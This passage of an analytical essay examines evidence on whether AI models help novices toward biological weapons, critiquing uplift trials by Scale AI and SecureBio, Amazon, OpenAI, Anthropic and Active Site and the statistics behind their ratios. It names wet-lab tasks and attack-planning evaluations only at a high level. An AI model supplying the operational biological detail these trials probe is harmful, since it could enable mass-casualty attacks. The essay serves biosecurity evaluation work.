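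These cases are good evidence that instructions alone are not enough, but they are less decisive about AI. The Soviet staff had documents but nobody to question until the designers arrived, and a model that answers questions and looks at photographs is in some ways closer to a visiting colleague than to a document. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists working side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words, but we can't tell from the history how much of what the visitors taught could be conveyed that way. A factory for a military programme also faced problems of scale that a small group might not.

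In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the emphasis on tacit knowledge altogether. They argue that assessments which rely on it create a false sense of security, because models can describe in words most of what a determined person needs. Their example is the Norwegian extremist who carried out the complex chemistry for his 2011 bomb without formal training. His case shows that motivation and patience can make up for a lack of credentials. But he made an explosive, and Olvera argues that biology is less forgiving than chemistry because a contaminating organism multiplies.

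Other evidence suggests that sceptics may overrate manual skill. A reader with laboratory experience replied to Olvera that most of the techniques need only ordinary coordination and first-year chemistry, and that Aum Shinrikyo was unusually incompetent. Ho and Berg observe that virologists discussing these risks don't treat physical skill as much more important than other obstacles. They add that some tacit knowledge isn't manual, so high scores on practical questions should worry even people who think tacit knowledge is the barrier.

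Götting was surprised when o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on VCT, a test meant to probe hands-on knowledge. He suggested that people may call such knowledge tacit because, unlike a model, they need years of experience to connect so many scattered details and hold them in mind. On this view, much of what virologists learn at the bench is information. They also learn manual skills, which no question set can measure.

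### Laboratories, materials and motive

A person also needs a laboratory. Ho and Berg report that virologists consider a suitable one expensive to assemble and hard to acquire unnoticed. Developers' tests barely address this obstacle. Anthropic's trial of written plans may cover how someone would try to get access to a laboratory, but it doesn't test whether they would succeed.

The common answer is that many people already work in laboratories, and some weapons might not need a sophisticated one. This shifts the concern from novices to people with some laboratory experience. A graduate student who wants to do harm already has the equipment and some of the manual skill, so they are more likely to lack knowledge. In the invented example, raising bench skill from 0.05 to 0.5 made the same model's contribution ten times larger. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed were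 more worried about skilled people than about novices.

If access and training were the only obstacles, though, attacks should be more common. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use them. She also pointed out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge or something else has prevented more.

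The rarity of attacks is reassuring about people with doctorates, but less so about the much larger number of people without them, who may include more who want to cause mass harm. Nobody knows how many of those people would try if they thought they could succeed.

### Precaution without proof

Ho and Berg took a position between the two camps on Claude Opus 4, judging the evidence of uplift weak but the safeguards largely justified. They saw some validity in the sceptics' complaint that the tests missed important physical obstacles. But they thought the tests covered a decent part of the process and the danger remained plausible. They also thought that demanding an answer to every physical objection might be too strict, given how difficult such tests are to run.

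These positions are consistent because a chance of danger like the 28% in the earlier invented example is much too low to assert that a model would help novices, but high enough to justify safeguards.

The verdict depends on the downsides of the precautions, and on this point the sceptics have a better case than their opponents usually admit. Peppin and colleagues cite the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that regulation based on worst cases can hold back medical research, and that several biosecurity programmes created after 2001 were expensive and ineffective. David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a common example. If fear of chatbots diverts money and political attention from such measures,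 a false alarm could leave people less safe.

But waiting for extraordinary evidence could mean waiting for an attack. A company can remove a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. This suggests requiring less evidence for adding cheap, reversible safeguards than for banning a technology or stopping its development. Peppin and colleagues' standard makes sense for a ban, but seems too demanding for a filter on dangerous virology questions.

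Righetti accepted in 2024 that expensive measures need better evidence than a question set can give. He wanted people to agree in advance on a trial realistic enough for its results to justify such measures. Otherwise, he warned, models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. GPT-5.5's results on SecureBio's question sets suggest he was about right on the timing.

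### The factual questions in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about how harmful each mistake would be, and no experiment will settle that. Much of the rest depends on facts that nobody has measured well, such as how much of a novice's missing skill a model can convey in words or by commenting on pictures. Brent and McKelvey think a model can convey most of the skill that matters, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the decisive part passes only between people who work together.

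The two sides also disagree about how far a determined person can already get with a search engine. If a search engine takes them nearly as far as a model would, high scores matter little, even if manual skill is no obstacle. They also disagree about whether a lack of knowledge stops people at all, or whether most people instead lack the laboratories, the materials or the wish to kill on a large scale.

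A model could help a beginner very little and a trained technician a great deal, or the reverse. NTI (2026) has proposed a working group on biological evaluations that would distinguish between these cases and examine whether published tests measure what they are supposed to and give consistent scores when repeated.

Finally, sceptics expect novices to make poor use of a model's knowledge by asking the wrong questions and missing its errors. Righetti noticed OpenAI figures that suggest otherwise. On one set of long-form questions, GPT-4o alone seemed to score about zero, yet novices who used it raised their scores from 20–30% to 50–70%. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two reports. If the comparison holds, a model's score can understate as well as overstate what its users achieve.

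## Whether a model's score predicts what its users achieve on screen

Researchers can find out how much of a model's ability reaches its users by giving the same questions to the model, to novices who have it, to novices who don't, and to experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used nearly this design on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The fourfold gain in accuracy mentioned in the first section comes from this trial.

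The researchers, mainly from the data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the question sets over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one coding or design task, with or without models. Those with models could use several leading ones from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They had up to an hour and a half for each VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

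### Four groups on the same questions

| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% on average | 31.0% |
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | – | 22.2% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best | – |

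A dash means that Zhang and colleagues had no such group or don't state its score in their text.

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work with organisms that infect people, novices with only the internet got about one question in ten right, experts three in ten, and novices with models four in ten. That last score was almost exactly the average for models working alone, so a model's score on this test was a very good guide to how well a novice could do with it. A model's score was a poor guide on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers general laboratory techniques, because novices with models got only about half as many questions right as a model alone. They also got fewer right than experts did.

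VCT falls in between. o3 alone scored 43.8% on the full test. If novices could have reached that score by copying o3's answers, they achieved (27.7 − 5.1) ÷ (43.8 − 5.1), or about 58%, of the possible gain.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices had up to 90. The novices' leads are also small given how few answers there were. Two participants answered each of the 60 VCT questions and each of the 40 on human pathogens, presumably one with models and one without. With 60 answers, the novices' VCT score of 27.7% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, as large as their lead over experts. With 40 answers, the standard error on human pathogens is about 8 points, and the lead is 10.

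The gap between novices with and without models is much more statistically reliable, at more than three times its standard error on both tests. But this calculation treats the answers as independent, although they all came from the same ten people. Those ten may also have been unusually good at getting help from AI. Most were paid staff, and some participants in the study had experience evaluating models or writing prompts for them. At least one may not have been a complete novice, having mentioned drawing on "past wet lab work" in notes on a LAB-Bench question.

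### What "4.16 times" measures

Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues estimate that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After adjusting for differences between people and questions, they put accuracy at about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is a ratio of about 3.4 rather than 4.16.

The 4.16 figure is probably a ratio of odds. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% gives odds of 0.053 and 17% gives odds of 0.205. Their ratio is 3.9, close to 4.16 given the rounding, and Zhang and colleagues label the interval as one for an odds ratio. Odds ratios are always further from 1 than the corresponding ratios of accuracy. The models therefore made novices about three and a half times as accurate, a gain of 12 percentage points, but these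 novices still got more than four-fifths of the questions wrong.

The 5% baseline partly reflects the choice of questions, since VCT questions are meant to have no answers online. Making a weapon would also involve many steps that are easy to look up, and a model would help less with those.

### How users fall short of a model or overtake it

Let m be the chance that the model alone answers a question correctly. Let a be the chance that the user ends up with the right answer when the model alone would have been right, and r the chance that the user does so when the model alone would have been wrong. Then the user's chance of success is:

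p₁ = m × a + (1 − m) × r

The model's score measures m. The user does worse than the model if they lose more of its right answers than they gain by correcting its wrong ones, and better if the reverse is true.

On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the model alone scored 49.2% and novices using it scored 25.3%. The novices therefore kept at most 51% (25.3 ÷ 49.2) of the model's right answers, and they kept that many only if they never corrected one of its errors. On the human pathogen questions, novices lost some of the model's right answers but gained nearly as many by answering correctly where the model was wrong. If they did as well on those questions as novices without a model (10.4%), they kept about 86% of the model's right answers.

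Some of the losses came from participants trusting the models too little. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most participants (83%) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to believe when they compared models. Someone without training in biology who checks a correct answer may reject it because a web page seems to contradict it. Participants also had to choose among models of different quality, whereas the 49.2% appears to be the best model's score.

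Participants were also badly overconfident, even with models. When those with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Those without models were right about 35% of the time at the same level of confidence, so the models improved people's judgement of their own answers.

A user can also get more out of a model than a program that asks each question only once. Participants' scores generally rose over a session if they had models and hardly changed if they didn't. Those with models could ask follow-up questions, search the web, or switch to another model. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini disagreed about whether water would be suitable for a step, and did outside research to settle it.

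Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, is weak evidence that people add much, even though it seems to show this advantage most clearly. Novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, but the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, so the scores correspond to five right answers and about four. Zhang and colleagues also stopped collecting data on this test early because a few participants had found the questions posted online.

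Refusals also affect models and users differently. On one long virology task, two models refused most or all of the requests and scored zero, but a person could try a different model. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. An AI annotator looked for complaints about safeguards in participants' notes, so anyone who didn't mention the subject counted as having had no difficulty. The annotations also look unreliable, because they include "LLM refusal" for 22% of participants in the control condition, who had no model.

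In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues found that models working alone did far better on medical problems than members of the public who used them. One possible reason is that people with a medical problem have to decide which symptoms to mention. In the biology trial, participants could paste the whole question into the model, including every detail an expert had thought relevant, so even that trial did not test whether novices can decide which details to include.

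### Tasks on which models added little

On the long virology task, novices with models scored 53.4% and novices without them 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone had received the scientific paper that describes the method, so participants mostly had to interpret a document and did not have to find it. Models can be very useful for finding a document but add nothing after that. The instructions also left out something that three of the ten marking criteria for the last part required, so the researchers marked participants on the other seven.

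A much larger trial found a similar gap between how well a model helps and how much its users' results improve. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 people. Except in the nuclear part, participants needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in it. They wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

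One group planned with the internet for a day and then revised the plan with the model on a second day. Another had only the internet, and a third had the model from the start. This design let the researchers measure how much the model helped people starting from nothing and how much it helped people improve an existing plan. They counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure of quality showed a statistically significant rise of at least a tenth of its scale in both comparisons.

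| Domain | Plans whose instruction from the model experts rated at expert level or above | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |

The chemical and radiological results differed, though they should have matched if the quality of a model's instruction predicted uplift. The rule for finding uplift is strict, so a "no" doesn't mean that the model had no effect. In the chemical domain, people who revised their plans with the model improved the practical side but not the science. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved results in one comparison and significantly worsened them in the other, so its effect may depend on whether a person already has a plan when they start using it.

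For biology, Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift, even though they tested far more people than answered the VCT questions. In their trial, 49 people had the model from the start and 90 began with the internet alone. The two trials don't necessarily conflict, because they used different models and Gupta and colleagues had specialists grade entire plans. A model that quadruples someone's score on hard questions may improve a whole plan only slightly if most of the plan depends on other things. Amazon, whose staff led the Gupta study, added safeguards in response to the radiological result and reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon repeated the tests.

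### The dispute over OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI ran an early version of such a trial in 2024, with 50 experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants worked through five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release, and OpenAI had their answers scored for accuracy from 0 to 10. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it. OpenAI concluded that the model provided at most a mild uplift, because the gains were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

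The Bonferroni correction reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real one. If researchers make ten comparisons and accept any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, they will often find something by luck. The correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so with ten comparisons they accept only results that chance would produce less than 0.5% of the time.

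Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. He wrote that the correction suits a search through many unrelated possibilities, but that OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether the model makes people more accurate. He expected that a single test on all the accuracy scores together would have been significant, and noted that GPT-4 was associated with higher scores in nine of the ten comparisons.

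Marcus is right about the main question, but his supporting arguments are weaker. In a separate analysis that counted only scores of at least 8 out of 10, experts did better with GPT-4 at all five stages. He compares this to five coins landing the same way up, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five stages, and a group that happens to include a few unusually able experts will tend to do better at every one. He also notes that experts were four times as likely to reach 8 out of 10 on formulation with GPT-4, but that was four people out of 25 compared with one out of 25. If the model made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to succeed anyway, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

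Whether a trial needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on what would count as a positive result. Gupta and colleagues needed a correction because they would have reported material uplift if any one of their many measures had passed, but OpenAI's question about overall accuracy did not need one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the significance threshold for new causal claims at 0.5%, even for a single comparison, and calls for estimates with confidence intervals instead of a simple verdict. A strict threshold reduces false discoveries, but it also makes a trial more likely to overlook real uplift, which is the more harmful mistake in a safety decision. A confidence interval is more useful to a developer than either verdict because it shows how large an uplift the trial has failed to rule out.

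GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. But any trial with 25 people per group would raise the same dispute over how to interpret its result.

### Anthropic's trials and the ceiling on ratios

Anthropic's trials are smaller still. In the 2025 trial of written plans for acquiring biological weapons, the uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. Gupta and colleagues list 8 to 10 people per condition in their comparison of earlier studies with their own.

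With so few people, the ratio is unstable because it divides by an uncertain baseline. Suppose individual scores typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points. The average of nine people then has a standard error of about 8 points. The internet group scored 25%, so Opus 4's ratio implies that the people who used it scored about 63%. If the internet group's true average were one standard error higher, at 33%, the ratio would be 1.9, and if it were one standard error lower, at 17%, the ratio would be 3.7. Anthropic's limit for acceptable uplift, 2.8, is well inside that range.

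The cut-off of five times that puzzled Ho and Berg uses the same baseline. If the marks stopped at 100%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times the baseline. That is above the acceptable limit, which corresponds to a score of 70%, but below the level of "significant additional risk". A ratio of five is possible only if the baseline is 20% or lower, so Anthropic may have chosen that ratio before it knew how well the internet group would do. Readers can't tell, because Anthropic published neither the marking scheme nor its reasons for choosing the cut-offs.

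The ceiling also makes ratios from different trials hard to compare. The next table includes a second kind of trial, in which Anthropic asked experts with doctorates or similar training to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic reports the uplift and the average score of the participants who had the model. Dividing that score by the uplift gives the approximate score of each control group.

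| Trial and model | Without model | With model | Ratio | Difference | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, several models | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 23 points | 19.6 |
| Human pathogen questions, several models | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31 points | 9.6 |
| Acquisition plans, Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | about 43% | 1.70 | 18 points | 4.0 |
| Acquisition plans, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | about 63% | 2.53 | 38 points | 4.0 |
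| Virus protocol, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 31% | 40.3% | 1.32 | 10 points | 3.3 |
| Virus protocol, Claude Opus 4 | about 27% | 49.8% | 1.82 | 22 points | 3.7 |
| Virus protocol, Claude Opus 4.5 | about 34% | 66.8% | 1.97 | 33 points | 2.9 |

The VCT trial has the largest ratio, but the acquisition trial with Opus 4 has the largest difference. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio in the virus trial rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, while the difference grew by half. This is partly because Anthropic had raised the time limit from two days to four, which also helped the control group. When the control group scores higher, the ratio and its highest possible value both fall, even if the model adds as many points as before.

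Anthropic had said in advance that an uplift of more than two times would be an important signal. The control group scored about 34%, so Opus 4.5's users needed about 68%. They scored 66.8%, about one percentage point short. Anthropic's account of the trial doesn't give the number of experts or a margin of error. Anthropic did disclose that Deloitte designed the trial, as well as the cut-offs, the change in the time limit and its doubts about whether written protocols reflect real work. It also said it estimates real-world uplift from such results with a probabilistic model, but did not describe that model.

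The second cut-off was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18, which avoids the ceiling problem. Participants averaged 9.57 with Sonnet 3.7, 8.36 with Opus 4 and 5.8 with Opus 4.5. A single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, so a protocol with six can earn two-thirds of the marks and still be useless. Both p₁ and p₀ could have been close to zero throughout.

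Two later models had mixed results. According to *Section 2*, the online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged 6.6 critical failures with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Another summary, *claude mythos preview*, gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 and adds that people with only the internet averaged 11.6. If the number of possible failures was still 18, Mythos Preview's users did better than the mark of 4.5 that Anthropic set in 2025. However, nobody produced a complete protocol.

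In these trials, model-only scores and users' results moved roughly together over large improvements, but the scores did little to predict small ones. Opus 4.5 did about as well as its immediate predecessors, or slightly better, on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests, but Anthropic found it "meaningfully more helpful" in the virus trial than the older models it had tried there. Opus 4.6 scored about the same as Opus 4.5 on VCT (48.3% and 47.7%), and its users made slightly more critical errors. Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, and its users made fewer. Differences between the groups of experts could account for some of this pattern.

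### Control groups, expectations and changing models

People in the control group of an uplift trial may use AI anyway, which makes the model look safer than it is. If a fifth of the control participants on VCT had secretly used models and done as well as those who were allowed to, the control score would have been 9.6% (0.8 × 5.1% + 0.2 × 27.7%) instead of 5.1%. The measured difference would have fallen by a fifth, from 23 percentage points to 18, but the ratio of the two scores would have fallen by almost half, from 5.4 to 2.9.

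Zhang and colleagues told control participants to turn off the AI summaries in their search engine and logged every use of models on their own platform. They could not rule out that models were used elsewhere, but the participants who answered questions were mostly hourly staff with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat. A trial that pays for performance would probably get more effort from its participants but also give them more reason to cheat.

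Participants' expectations can bias a trial in the other direction. A language model has no convincing placebo, so participants know which group they are in. Several control participants wrote that a model would have made the task much easier. They could stop once they felt they were making no progress, and someone who believes they lack the right tool may stop sooner. Part of the measured uplift could therefore reflect discouragement in the control group, which a real attacker who never expected to have a model might not feel.

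When people grade the work, the model's prose can affect the marks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length without improving the substance. In the biology trial, participants' notes were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear with models. These differences could not affect the multiple-choice scores, but they might affect the grading of a written plan. Gupta and colleagues removed phrases that revealed the use of a model and told graders to accept bullet points if they covered the necessary steps, but graders may still have recognised the style.

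Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and Zhang and colleagues added it because real users would have had it too. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Keeping the same models throughout would have made the comparison cleaner, but the trial would have tested tools that people had already begun to replace.

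## Whether help on screen carries over to laboratory work

The trials so far graded only answers and written plans. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit research group, gave novices eight weeks in a laboratory and tested what they produced. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

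Most forecasters expected a different result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the outcome. The median forecast was 12% without models and 27% with them. The virologists' median forecasts were 30% and 40%, so the people who knew the work best seem to have been the most optimistic about beginners, though 17 is a small sample.

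### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. None of the participants had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They were therefore a fair match for the people with a basic technical background described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and OpenAI's High level.

The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and dividing, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to use cells to produce a harmless virus. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also did a warm-up with pipettes and a task measuring RNA. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

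The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before an independent statistician assigned them to groups. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four of its members reported occasionally using them anyway, but excluding those four people changed none of the conclusions.

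The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, and staff at several AI companies helped design it. But Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance and settled their analysis before they learned who had been in which group. After the trial, but also before they knew the groups, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because they had supplied too little of one material.

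Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task. The table shows these rates as numbers of people, alongside the rates the planners had assumed.

| Task | Planners' assumption, without and with models | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes | – | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
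| Growing cells (core) | 53% and 58% | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 58.5% and 85.5% | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 42% and 63% | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | – | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% and 40.4% | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

More than half of the internet group grew cells without a model, although this depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, the kind of tacit knowledge that sceptics consider the main barrier. Assembling DNA depends more on working out which pieces and reagents to use. A model might have supplied that information, but the model group did no better than the internet group. Hong and colleagues report that models frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Participants with models requested materials sooner than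 the others, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate.

The DNA assembly task also explains why the model group led on two of the three core tasks, yet fewer of its members completed all three. Participants had to succeed with cells before they could attempt the virus, so anyone who assembled the DNA and produced the virus had completed all three tasks. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them had also assembled the DNA. In the internet group, nine people produced the virus, and five of them had also assembled the DNA.

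### How little nine completions can show

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. A trial of that size is much less informative when hardly anyone finishes. Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 people in the model group (17%) would have had to finish for the difference to be significant under the trial's own test.

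If models double the odds of finishing, from 5:71 to 10:71, the chance of finishing rises from 6.6% to about 12%. On average, nine or ten of the 77 people with models would then finish, which is too few to detect the effect reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

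The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. If two more people with models had finished, the model group would have been ahead.

The trial is more informative about large effects than small ones. The interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6.9 points in favour of models. The planners had assumed a gain of about 22 points, and the median forecasts were 15 points apart, both well outside this interval. But the interval includes a gain of 6.9 points, which would mean 69 more successes for every thousand people who tried.

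### Partial progress and the estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also examined how far the others got. They divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the model group than in the internet-only group. (Active Site's summary, which seems to count the steps differently, gives 16 of 17.) The exception was the last step in assembling DNA. In the model group, 22 people made at least one of the two products acceptably and 12 went on to make both without errors, compared with 18 and 14 in the internet-only group.

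A lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had passed the first four, so a group in which more people get started will tend to stay ahead. The models did apparently help people start, and that could matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the model group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates, 69% against 55%, narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 62.5%, p = 0.025), but would not have been after a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks that Hong and colleagues tested this way. They made no correction, reasoning that each task measured a distinct skill.

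A single Bayesian analysis then combined the results from all five tasks. It pulls the estimated effect for each task towards the average across tasks, most strongly for tasks with little data. It also accounts for differences in ability between participants, so that one gifted person's five successes don't count as five independent pieces of evidence. The researchers estimated that using a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

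The same analysis gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, even though fewer people finished it with models than without. The ratio is above 1 because the estimate borrows from the tasks on which models seemed to help. How much weight it deserves depends on whether the five tasks are similar enough for results on one to improve the estimates for the others. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after low completion rates made the planned one uninformative. The figure of 1.4 is a reasonable best guess, but the trial didn't establish that the models helped at all.

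### Beside the models' virology scores

Everyone in the model group could use o3, which had already outperformed 94% of the virologists on VCT, and four of them finished.

This result is good evidence that a model can outscore virologists on VCT without enabling most novices to do a virologist's work in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence against VCT as a test of what models know, because most participants never got far enough to face the sort of problem that VCT covers. Only 23 of the 153 produced the virus in the required quantity. Many got stuck earlier, on assembling DNA, which is closer to the Cloning Scenarios test. On that test o1-preview had scored well below experts in 2024, though the newer models in the trial may have done better. Looking at the scores on both tests might have made the result less surprising than looking at VCT alone.

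Some of the information the models could have provided probably never reached the participants. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models. Many VCT questions include an image, yet 40% of the model group apparently never uploaded one. That figure excludes uploads to Claude, which Hong and colleagues had no record of. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit.

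People with and without access to models both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial can't show how much of the gap between the models' test scores and participants' success in the laboratory came from wrong advice, poor questions, or poor manual skill. The case for using model-only tests to rule out uplift rests on what we can infer when a model fails. These models had passed, so the trial doesn't weaken that case.

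### Smaller laboratory studies

Two pilots show how much a laboratory study depends on the difficulty of its task. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each had three days to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein from it. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1.

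On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, as did one of the five who had the internet but not the model. If the model made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, at least three of them would be in the model group about 26% of the time. A second attempt added one success to each group, which makes four against two, although the paper gives the internet group's total as three. The comparison also doesn't isolate the model's effect, because an expert offered help to anyone who was stuck.

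Romero-Severson and colleagues think that studies like theirs should focus on how models help or fail to help, and some of their observations are more useful than the counts. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a model with vision and speech that kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 did not make that mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

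Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller trial from 2024, in which eight people followed fairly basic laboratory protocols with or without Claude. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. A model can add little when nearly everyone succeeds without one. Anthropic took the result as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think, and helped sponsor Active Site's trial to find out more.

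Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, because these leave the most room for improvement. But almost nobody could complete Active Site's core sequence, with or without a model. A trial is most sensitive when people can complete the task with the model but not without it, and researchers can't know in advance which tasks those are. Larger pilots would help, as would recording progress on each part of the task.

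Britain's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. That result covers writing the protocol, not carrying it out, and a fivefold gain can still leave most people failing if the baseline is low. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model. How much of that success is uplift depends on how many could have succeeded without the model. In Active Site's trial, for example, 42 people grew cells with only the internet.

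### How volunteers differ from attackers

Active Site's trial may understate what models could do for an attacker, for several reasons. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study at home, while an attacker might spend a year. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, a weaker motive than most attackers would have. In an essay for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, adds that people may learn to use models better and that other developers may build tools that make a model more useful. Hong and colleagues accordingly warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

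A longer trial would not necessarily show more uplift. If models mainly help people learn faster, as the results for growing cells suggest, the internet group might catch up. But more of the people using models might finish if they were already closer to finishing when the trial ended. The trial was too short to tell which is more likely.

Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. The virus was harmless and is generally considered easier to produce than influenza. The models also lacked the classifiers that an ordinary customer would face.

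Easier conditions can increase the difference between the groups without changing the ratio, as greater bench skill did in the earlier invented example. If models help people obtain a laboratory, the trial does not measure that part of the uplift.

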